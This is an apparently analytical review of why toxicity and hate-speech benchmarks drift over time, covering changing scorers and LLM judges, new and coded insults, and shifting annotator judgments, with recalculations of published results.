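In the OpenAI forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, the developer adharbertwork reported that flagged texts rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000 after switching from the old model to omni-moderation-latest. This is one person's experience, and the developer had set custom cutoffs for the old model. But many benchmarks also use a fixed cutoff, so a similar upgrade could affect them in the same way.

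### Guard models

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, which judge whether a text complies with a policy that the user writes into the prompt. Users can download both models and keep a fixed version. Because users write the policy, they could use the same model to apply Jigsaw's definition of toxicity or a platform's rules on hate speech.

This flexibility makes the prompt part of the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers keep track of prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw kept track of its models. Two papers that used the same version of a guard model with different policies would have used different scorers.

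Even small differences in a policy's wording can change a model's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked four small general-purpose models to use a policy to judge whether AI agents had acted safely. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving an exception to the beginning, and had three annotators confirm that the versions were equivalent. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, in addition to those that changed when the same prompt was repeated. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such extra changes.

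When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. The paper describes the judges' reactions to real and cosmetic changes as comparable in strength, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The judges clearly responded to the policy, but a 9% change is still large compared with the differences between models on a toxicity benchmark. In HELM, a drop of 1.7 percentage points moved a model by 12 places.

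A judge may also fail to apply the definition it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 general models and specialized safety judges with different definitions of safety. The judges could use new information in the prompt, but they rarely changed their verdicts when a definition conflicted with what they had learned in training. If this is also true of toxicity, a guard model given Jigsaw's definition may still apply one closer to its developer's.

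### General language models as judges

Researchers can also ask an ordinary language model to rate how toxic a text is. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, did this to measure how severe the toxicity was, which Perspective scores don't show.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared language-model judges with people. They had the language model Grok 4.1 write sentences of varying toxicity, and 15 people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Ten other language models then rated 521 of the sentences. Each model used three prompts of different lengths and four rating scales, which made 120 judges. They converted every rating to the 1-to-7 scale.

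The judges' mean ratings differed from the human mean by only 0.16 points on average. Perspective's mean was 0.82 points below the human mean, and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that language models are much more reliable than the older classifiers for this purpose.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. The researchers converted the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores to the human raters' 1-to-7 scale by stretching the range evenly, so 0.5 became 4. But if hardly anyone would call a slightly rude sentence toxic, its Perspective score should be close to 0, which converts to about 1, while people might reasonably rate it 2 or 3. A classifier could rank all the sentences correctly and still appear to underrate toxicity badly by this measure. The researchers also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters.

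The result is still a useful estimate of the effect of changing scorers. A gap of 0.82 points on this scale equals about 0.14 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. If a researcher replaced Perspective with a typical judge partway through a series, average toxicity on texts like these would appear to jump by roughly that much.

The judges' settings also affected the scores. The table shows how many points the average toxicity rating moved on the 1-to-7 scale when Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed one setting and kept the others fixed.

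| Setting changed | Average change | Largest change | Average change without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Length of prompt | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Much of the rating scale's effect came from the −3 to 3 scale. The judges seem to have treated 0 as "neutral" and given it to harmless sentences, although it was meant to be the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Without that scale, the choice of model mattered most. No model was the best judge in every combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 agreed best with people in four of the twelve but came ninth out of ten in two others.

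### New versions of a judge

Replacing a benchmark's judge with its next version amounts to using a different model as the judge. The clearest measurements of the effect come from tasks other than toxicity. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell from the earlier version to the later one by 52 percentage points for one pair and 53 for the other. Repeating the review with the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

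A newer version of a judge can be more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models as judges of research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on specially written test items, but the difference was less clear on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A toxicity judge that did this would be nearly useless for ranking models, even if its average score looked normal.

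*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes, and each made the judges grade essays more harshly or more leniently. The direction of the shift varied even between successive versions from one company, so nobody could correct for the next upgrade in advance.

Upgrading a judge doesn't necessarily improve it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable gain from one MiniMax release to the next. Perspective's updates probably corrected many errors, which partly made up for the lost comparability. Researchers who use a language model as a judge may lose comparability without getting a better judge.

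Changes of 50 percentage points seem unlikely for toxicity. Deciding whether to accept a research paper is probably harder than recognizing an insult, and the 120 toxicity judges mostly agreed with one another. But much smaller shifts can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

### Limits on fixing a version

Fixing the version doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers, with the versions fixed and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts still changed between runs. Most of these changes averaged out, and the main judge put the same models at the top each time. But the two noisiest judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

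Companies also withdraw old versions. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash was one of the ten models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, so anyone who repeats their experiment with the original code will get a different judge. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison of two versions of Gemini Pro when the older one disappeared from the platform during the study.

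Google announced the replacement, whereas Jigsaw made some of its changes without notice. Even when a change is announced, though, researchers can no longer use the old judge. An open-weight model avoids this problem if researchers keep a copy and run it themselves. The immigration study used one, Gemma 3 4B, mainly because it was cheap. GPT-4.1-nano had performed better but would have cost nearly ten times as much through OpenAI's service.

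### Agreement between the scorers

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on the same artificial sentences about different groups. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* summarizes the results. Mistral's moderation endpoint was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, while OpenAI's was less consistent. GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured. The systems agreed more closely on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education or class.

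GPT-4o's scores might therefore be more comparable with old Perspective results than scores from Mistral's endpoint would be. But the study used template sentences that paired a group with a hateful phrase, and most of what current language models write is harmless. Agreement on those sentences is weak evidence of agreement on the rare toxic texts in a benchmark run.

Simple agreement rates can be misleading when toxic texts are rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often appeared to agree only because they called almost everything safe. If two scorers each flag 1% of texts as toxic but never flag the same ones, they still agree on 98% of texts, which is slightly less than they would by chance.

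A better test would compare how the two scorers rank a set with many toxic and borderline texts. Researchers who already have access to Perspective can run this test on the outputs of current models until December 31. After that, they will have to rely on the archive and any other saved scores.

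## New words and shifting meanings in abusive language

People keep finding new ways to insult each other, so a benchmark can lose validity even if nobody changes its texts, labels or scorer.

### How abusive language changes

Several kinds of change cause trouble for a scorer:

- New terms: people coin words such as "covidiot", which appeared in 2020 as an insult for someone who ignored pandemic rules.
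- New meanings: an ordinary word becomes an insult. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a political insult in Britain.
- New targets: abuse follows the news. In 2020 people circulated a doctored video of the Al Jazeera journalist Ghada Oueiss in a jacuzzi, and many hateful messages then referred to the supposed incident. Nothing about the word "jacuzzi" would have warned a classifier.
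- Coded language: people disguise a word's spelling or replace it with a code word that insiders understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes how users of platforms such as TikTok develop these codes together to get past automatic moderation.
- Reclaimed slurs: members of a group start using a slur for themselves, often in a friendly way, so the same word can be an attack from one speaker and a greeting from another.

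A word that gains an insulting meaning usually keeps its old one. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) mentions "snowflake", "karen" and "ratchet", which still refer to weather, people and tools. A fixed list of banned words can't distinguish the two meanings, so it flags weather reports if it includes "snowflake" and misses the insult if it doesn't.

Franzese and colleagues built a lexicon of such words. They started with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists of offensive terms and kept 19 words, with 73 neutral and 44 derogatory meanings in total. A word had to appear both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, which ruled out recent coinages, and pass several other filters. The small number of words therefore doesn't mean that such shifts are rare.

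At one stage they asked a language model whether a word had both offensive and harmless meanings, but gave it only the dictionary definitions, without the word itself. They did this because language models tend to treat a term that is offensive today as if it always was. The same tendency could cause errors when old comments are rescored. A commenter who mentioned Karen in 2012 was probably talking about someone with that name, but a 2026 scorer might label the comment an insult.

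### How a classifier falls behind

A classifier learns from labeled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in toxic comments. It is likely to miss an insult that uses a new term, because it has seen few or no examples of that term. It is also likely to miss "gammon" used as an insult if the word appeared only in recipes in the training data, because it has learned to associate the word with harmless text. With reclaimed slurs, the classifier makes the opposite error and flags harmless comments, because it has learned to treat those words as strong evidence of abuse.

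Large language models can often work out what a new insult means from the rest of the sentence. Almost any of them should understand "Shut up, you stupid gammon." But Franzese and colleagues point out that people often choose ambiguous wording so that they can deny any offensive intent.

Language drift affects a benchmark like RealToxicityPrompts in two ways. Its sentences come from web pages written before 2020, so it can't test how a model responds to insults that appeared later. And if a model writes one of these newer insults in a continuation, an old scorer may give it a low toxicity score. This second problem favors recent models. A model trained on text from 2025 can look less toxic than it is because it may have learned insults that are missing from the training data of a scorer built in 2020.

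### Early tests that split data by date

Researchers usually test a classifier by setting aside a random part of a dataset. The test posts then come from the same months as the training posts and mention the same events. To measure the effect of time, researchers can train on the older posts and test on the newer ones.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with Italian tweets about immigrants. Training data from shortly before the test period helped a lot, but simply adding more data did not.

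Jin and colleagues compared random and chronological splits on five datasets in four languages. They kept the proportion of abusive posts the same in the training and test sets, so a change in that proportion can't explain their results. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive posts, for similar classifiers trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split |
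|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods generally lead to larger drops, but the Chinese posts cover by far the longest period and show almost no drop. How the data was collected seems to matter more. The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", while the 33-month English dataset came partly from searches for an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. Tweets about the show appeared mostly in the later part of the data.

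As a result, most of the abusive tweets in the later test set were about the show's contestants, whom the classifier had hardly seen in training. The best classifier caught 84% of the abusive tweets with a random split but only 40% with a chronological one. The tweets it flagged with the chronological split were slightly more likely to be abusive than those it flagged with the random split. One tweet it missed called a contestant "such a horrible person" and hoped that the contestant's team would be eliminated. The human annotators knew the show and labeled the tweet as sexist, but it is hard to see how a classifier could have inferred that label from the text.

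This is a change of topic, not strictly of vocabulary. Removing topic-specific words reduced the best classifier's drop in macro F1 only from 0.129 to 0.097. This is a weak test of the explanation, because little in a tweet about a contestant identifies its target once the name is removed.

Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model that they hadn't trained on any of these datasets. Its macro F1 was higher on the later tweets (0.71) than on the random test set (0.64). The later tweets also contained more swearing. The trained classifiers' scores therefore dropped because the test data differed from the training data, not because the later tweets were harder to judge.

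Models can also do worse on texts older than their training data. *ParsHate* (2026) tested a model trained on Persian posts from 2020 to early 2023 on posts from each year between 2013 and 2022. The model did worse on the earlier years, and training on posts from all the years gave more stable results. A newer scorer is therefore not always better for old texts.

### Twenty models on dated posts

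These experiments were about classifiers. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked whether language drift also undermines the benchmarks people use to compare models. They tested 20 models without training them for the task, including several sizes of the open models FLAN-T5 and mT0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service and the Perspective API. The tests were:

1. Dated posts: the models classified Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022, and the researchers computed F1 separately for each year.
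2. New words: the models classified 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word, with an established word in one sentence and a recent coinage in the other.
3. Static benchmarks: the models classified texts from four existing hate speech datasets without dates, so that the researchers could compare the rankings.

GPT-4o had the best average on the dated posts, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most other models also did worse on newer hateful posts and better on newer non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older word associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

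The data are poorly suited to testing this explanation. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) collected the comments for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* from forums related to Singapore and its languages, and filtered out English. Of the 3,000 test comments, 2,476 are in Indonesian. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used an English version, and the only English version that Haber and colleagues describe is a machine translation. Machine translation is unlikely to preserve new slang, and it would not translate an Indonesian insult as "gammon".

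The test is also closer to one of toxicity than of hate speech. Haber and colleagues labeled "online attacks", and of the 945 attacks in the test set, 679 target an individual and only 81 target a social group. Di Bonaventura and colleagues treated these attacks as hate speech but asked the models to choose between "respectful" and "toxic".

GPT-4o's training data also gives reason to doubt that language drift caused the decline. The data ran to October 2023, so the model could have learned any word that people were using in 2022.

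### How F1 depends on the share of hateful posts

F1 combines two measures. Recall is the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are really hateful. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is the same as

F1 = 2 × (hateful posts flagged) / (all hateful posts + all posts flagged).

A classifier's F1 score can fall even when the classifier is as good as before, because a test set with a smaller share of hateful posts has fewer for it to find and more harmless ones for it to flag wrongly. Suppose a classifier always catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 posts are hateful, it flags 400 correctly and 150 by mistake, so its F1 is 800/(500 + 550), or 0.76. If only 294 are hateful, it flags 235 correctly and 212 by mistake, so its F1 is 470/(294 + 447), or 0.63.

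Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't report the share of hateful posts in each year, but their results for the smallest FLAN-T5 model are enough to calculate it. The model's F1 on hateful posts is zero in every year, so it apparently labeled every post non-hateful. If so, its F1 on non-hateful posts is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the non-hateful share. That F1 was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which gives *q* = 0.505 and *q* = 0.706, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%. The model's F1 on non-hateful posts rose by 0.16 even though it gave every post the same label in both years.

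The table applies this calculation to every year. The GPT-4o scores come from the paper, while the shares and the last column are recalculated from its published scores.

| Year | Implied share of hateful posts | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | F1 of a classifier that never changes (80% caught, 30% wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
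| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The unchanging classifier's scores closely follow GPT-4o's, so most of GPT-4o's decline reflects the mix of posts. GPT-4o's error rates can be calculated from the share of hateful posts and its F1 scores on hateful and non-hateful posts. Its false alarm rate rose from about 30% in 2017 to 36% in 2022, which accounts for the small remaining difference. It caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, though it should have caught fewer in 2022 if the models were failing to recognize new insults.

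The same method weakens the paper's example of a declining model. The F1 of mT0-large on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but in both years the model caught about 49% of them and wrongly flagged about 44% of the other posts. The Perspective API caught roughly a third of hateful posts in both years.

The share of hateful posts that FLAN-T5-large caught fell by about ten percentage points, while GPT-3.5-turbo's share rose slightly. Some models may really have got worse, but even a ten-point change could be due to chance. The published scores are consistent with a 2017 sample of only about 120 posts, 60 of them hateful. With so few posts, a measured catch rate can easily be off by five points or more in either direction.

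The older experiment on Italian tweets has the same weakness. A classifier's F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.56 in September 2018 to 0.33 in February 2019, but this is weak evidence of aging because the share of hateful tweets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. The classifier's recall rose from 54% to 71%, though it also produced more false alarms. If the share had stayed at 32.5%, the February error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.64, higher than in September.

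Language drift can still do harm. Jin and colleagues kept the class balance constant and found large drops on two of their five datasets. But a falling F1 isn't enough to show drift. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate for each year, since neither changes just because hateful posts become rarer.

The effect is even larger in real traffic than on a test set. If 1% of posts are hateful, the unchanging classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.05. *HateDay* (2025) tested public detectors on a day's tweets and found that they performed too poorly for automatic moderation.

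### Whether static benchmarks still rank models correctly

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the rankings from the four static benchmarks with those from the dated posts and the new-word test. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and seven were negative. The researchers conclude that static benchmarks are an unreliable guide to how models handle changing language.

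Even if these figures are right, they don't establish a negative relationship, because all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. With only 20 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.38 in either direction for its interval to exclude zero.

However, the figures don't match the paper's own tables. Recalculating the correlations from the models' rankings by published macro F1 score gives eight positive values, from 0.57 to 0.75. For HateCheck and the dated posts, for example, the paper reports −0.27, but the tables give 0.70. The correlations between the static benchmarks don't match either. For HateCheck and Dynabench, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, the paper reports 0.39, but the tables give 0.93. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. By the paper's formula, even the lowest recalculated correlation has a 90% interval of 0.24 to 0.78,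 which excludes zero.

Models that did well on the old benchmarks usually did well on the dated posts too. Much of this agreement comes from weak models that do badly on everything, such as the smallest versions of FLAN-T5 and mT0. Among the ten models with the best results on the dated posts, the correlation with HateCheck is −0.13. A classifier trained on all four rounds of Dynabench data came first on HateCheck and ninth on the dated posts, while GPT-4o came fifth on HateCheck and first on the dated posts. A static benchmark may separate poor models from decent ones but help little in choosing among the best. Language drift need not be the reason for these differences in ranking, since the tests also differ in source, labels and translation.

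### The effect of a single new word

In the new-word test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured how often a model's classification of a sentence changed when they replaced an established word with a new one. The new terms dated from 2020 to 2023 and included "doomscrolling" and "long covid". The replacement was meant to preserve the sentence's meaning, so the classification should have stayed the same.

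Six of the 20 models changed labels on more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large changed most often, at 16%, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo at 15%. GPT-4o changed labels on 9% of the pairs and the Perspective API on 3%. Perspective also had the highest macro F1 on these sentences, 0.71. Larger models weren't consistently more stable than smaller ones, and some models avoided changes only by giving every sentence the same label.

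It is less clear that the words' novelty caused the changes. A model might change its verdict after any substitution, and the researchers didn't test this by replacing the established word with another established word. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended in September 2021, so if novelty were the cause, words from 2022 should have changed its verdict more often than words from 2020. It changed its verdict on 12% of the pairs for both years and on 22% for 2021, so the rate did not rise steadily with newer words.

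The test is also a poor measure of how well scorers detect new insults. Most of the coinages have nothing to do with abuse, so a scorer could pass and still miss every slur coined since 2020. OpenAI's moderation service apparently labeled every sentence non-hateful. If so, its macro F1 implies that only about 6% of the sentences (21 of 341) were hateful.

### Newer models and coded language

GPT-4o was the strongest model in these experiments. Much better models have appeared since, but there is little evidence on how they handle new insults. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on coded language in Chinese online reviews. Given a definition and some examples, the models had to decide whether a review contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews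 but also raised more false alarms. People use similar tricks to get insults past moderators, though a disguised complaint about food is not itself abuse.

A judge's score for coded abuse may depend on whether the prompt tells it to look for hidden meanings. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of whether language models can decode the private vocabulary of extremist groups, describes an earlier test on a glossary of about 300 dog whistles, expressions with a hidden and often hateful meaning for insiders. The language model in that test explained the hidden meanings better when the prompt defined the term "dog whistle".

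Even a capable model can't have learned a term coined after its training ended. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) addresses this by using language models with access to a search engine to judge new Chinese terms. Search could keep a scorer's vocabulary current without retraining, but it would make the scores harder to reproduce, because the same model could score the same sentence differently when the search results change.

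### Posts that disappear

Datasets of social media posts can also lose content. Twitter's rules long restricted sharing full tweets, so many researchers published only the tweets' ID numbers and labels. Anyone using such a dataset had to download the tweets again and could not get those that users or the platform had deleted.

Jin and colleagues found that some tweets in the Italian dataset in their study were no longer available. The dataset originally had 6,928 tweets from 2015 to 2017. After they downloaded the tweets again and removed duplicates and tweets without a date, 3,962 (57%) were left. At most 43% of the tweets had disappeared, since the cleaning caused some of the loss.

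The most abusive tweets are probably the first to go missing, because platforms delete abusive posts and suspend the people who write them. Two teams that download the same dataset a few years apart could then test their classifiers on different sets of tweets, with a smaller share of hateful ones in the later set. The later team would tend to get a lower F1 even with an identical classifier, by the same arithmetic as before.

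## Whose judgment the labels record, and how it changes

Labels can go out of date even when the texts and the meanings of the words stay the same, because people's opinions about what is offensive change. This norm drift is plausible but hard to measure, because labels also change for other reasons when people judge the same texts again.

### From several votes to one label

To label a comment, researchers give several annotators written instructions and store the majority vote. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment toxic. If one of the three changes their mind, the label changes from "toxic" to "non-toxic", and a scorer that was right about this comment is now wrong. If all five had agreed, one change of mind would not have changed the label. Someone who sees only the final labels can't tell a split vote from a unanimous one.

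A single rater's vote can decide many of the labels in Civil Comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 66% of the comments have only four raters. If exactly two of the four called a comment toxic or very toxic, it counts as toxic, but it would not if either of them had voted differently.

The number of raters can also change a research finding. Yue measured how much more often people gave toxic replies to toxic comments than to other comments. The ratio was 2.39 when all of a comment's raters voted on its label and 1.63 when a single rater decided. A single rater's label is noisier, which weakens the measured relationship.

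### How annotators differ

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive they found 15 short posts. Five were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly some of their traits correlated with their average ratings.

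| Trait of the annotator | Correlation with offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts | Correlation with offensiveness ratings of posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | not significant |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |

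Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing more offensive. Adding conservatives to a panel would therefore make it stricter about some texts and more lenient about others. If a whole country moved in one political direction, its annotators' labels would probably shift in the same uneven way.

Beliefs mattered more than race in this study. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. But the researchers had picked the posts as clear examples of each type, so the effects on ordinary posts may be smaller. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Participants with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but support for unrestricted speech was no longer significantly linked to how offensive people found them.

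In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues gave the same instructions to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments.

The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool rated 10% of comments as toxic, the control pool would rate about 9.6% that way. The control pool didn't differ significantly from the African American pool on toxicity, though its odds of rating a comment as a threat were only 0.71 times as high. All the raters had passed a screening test that explained the right answers, which probably made the pools more alike.

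The pools differed more on individual comments. For about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since two groups of five people from the same pool would sometimes differ by a point too. Goyal and colleagues note that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no gap. However, they had chosen two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect.

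Random disagreement is also a problem in *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which had people relabel posts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated each post, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. But agreement among annotators was so low that, by a rough calculation from the published agreement scores, two panels of three from the same population would disagree on about a quarter of the posts. The direction of the differences is better evidence of a group effect. Outsiders were more likely to call posts toxic overall, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people.

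*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports the widest comparison, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated comments from Jigsaw's datasets for offensiveness. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. Regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

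Individual differences between raters matter most when a panel is small, because the label then depends heavily on who saw the comment. They average out over thousands of raters, but differences between countries don't. On a five-point scale starting at 0, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region that includes China to 1.19 in Arab countries. A company that moved its labeling work from one region to another could therefore change its rate of toxic labels even if no rater's opinions changed. Jigsaw didn't document its annotators' demographics, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so researchers can't rule out such a shift in its data or recruit a matching panel to label the comments again.

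In a small team, one annotator can have a large effect on the labels. Six annotators labeled TikTok content for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), and one called 34% to 37% of items anti-immigrant, compared with 16% to 29% for the others. Most items in the main round had only one annotator. In a labeling project for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Someone who compared only the totals before and after such a staff change might conclude that attitudes to stigma had changed.

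### How often people agree with themselves

People don't always give the same answer when they label a text again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. On 50 items about offensive language, the workers gave the same answer 74.4% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have produced a match about half the time. An earlier study of hate speech, with a similar interval, found 74.5%.

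Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so annotators' answers would probably be more stable on most texts. But one changed vote can reverse the label on such items. Suppose five annotators split three to two in favor of "toxic", and each has a 74% chance of repeating their answer, independently of the others. If they vote again two weeks later, the majority will switch to "not toxic" about 39% of the time.

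Few studies ask the same people to label the same items twice. In a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, and only one of those was about abusive language. The longest interval between labelings was a year. Two of the papers, both on other tasks, compared different intervals, and annotators were less consistent after longer ones.

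More recent projects include such a check. For *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion and manipulation of teenagers, annotators labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again without seeing their earlier answers. This design measures how consistent annotators are during a project, but the second round comes too soon to detect a change in social norms.

Annotators also learn as they work. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators labeling posts from Myanmar discussed their disagreements between rounds, and their agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. The annotators for *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) needed less and less context to reach a decision. Both changes came from practice, so a difference between a person's first and last labels doesn't necessarily reflect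 a change in their values.

### Separating real change from other causes

When a new round of labeling gives different results, the same people may have changed their minds, different people may have done the work, or the instructions may have changed. Most relabeling projects are meant to correct or enrich a dataset, so they don't separate these causes.

For *Digital Guardians*, GPT-4o classified a test set of German newspaper comments, and three annotators rechecked the 314 comments whose existing labels differed from its classifications. The share of hate speech in the set rose from 20.7% to 25.2%. The annotators applied the existing guidelines, and because they rechecked only these comments, every label they changed moved toward GPT-4o's answer. The increase is therefore not evidence that Germans had become less tolerant.

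Other projects changed the task. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabeled hate speech data under the United Nations' definition. When its annotators disagreed, they looked up the post's author and talked until they reached a consensus. For *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people gave items from public datasets several labels each. Either project may have improved the data, but comparing the old and new labels would not separate the effect of the new rules from any change in opinion.

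Language models now do some of the labeling, and a switch from human raters to a model can also be mistaken for a change in norms. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments using the same question that the human raters had answered. Haiku called 22% of the comments toxic, while a majority of each comment's human raters had called 7.6% toxic. Haiku tended to treat words such as "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

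Haiku labeled far more consistently than people usually do. When Yue reran it on a sample, only 2.4% of its labels changed, so it presumably repeated most of its errors.

The evidence for norm drift is a net shift in answers, not a high rate of changed answers, which can come from inconsistency alone. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions twice and change 260 of their answers. If 130 go from toxic to non-toxic and 130 go the other way, people are inconsistent but no more tolerant than before. If 160 go from toxic to non-toxic and 100 go the other way, the share of toxic answers has fallen by six percentage points.

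A study could isolate real change as follows:

1. Use the same texts, questions and layout in every round, and repeat the rounds over several years.
2. Bring back some of the same people each time, to see whether individuals change their minds.
3. Also recruit a fresh random sample from the same population in each round. These people have had no practice, and the sample reflects the arrival of younger generations.
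4. Repeat the first round after a few weeks, to measure how much answers vary when norms have had little time to change.
5. If the instructions have to change, give a random half of the annotators the old version for one more round.

Old texts would still cause some trouble, because readers forget the events behind them. Someone who has never heard of *My Kitchen Rules* may find a tweet about one of its contestants puzzling and call it harmless. The researchers would need to give this background in every round or ask annotators whether they understood the text.

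None of the studies above follows this design over years. Goyal and colleagues compared different people at one time, and Abercrombie and colleagues compared the same people after two weeks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated annotators whose judgments changed over time because its 24,783 labeled tweets contained no record of how annotators' accuracy changed.

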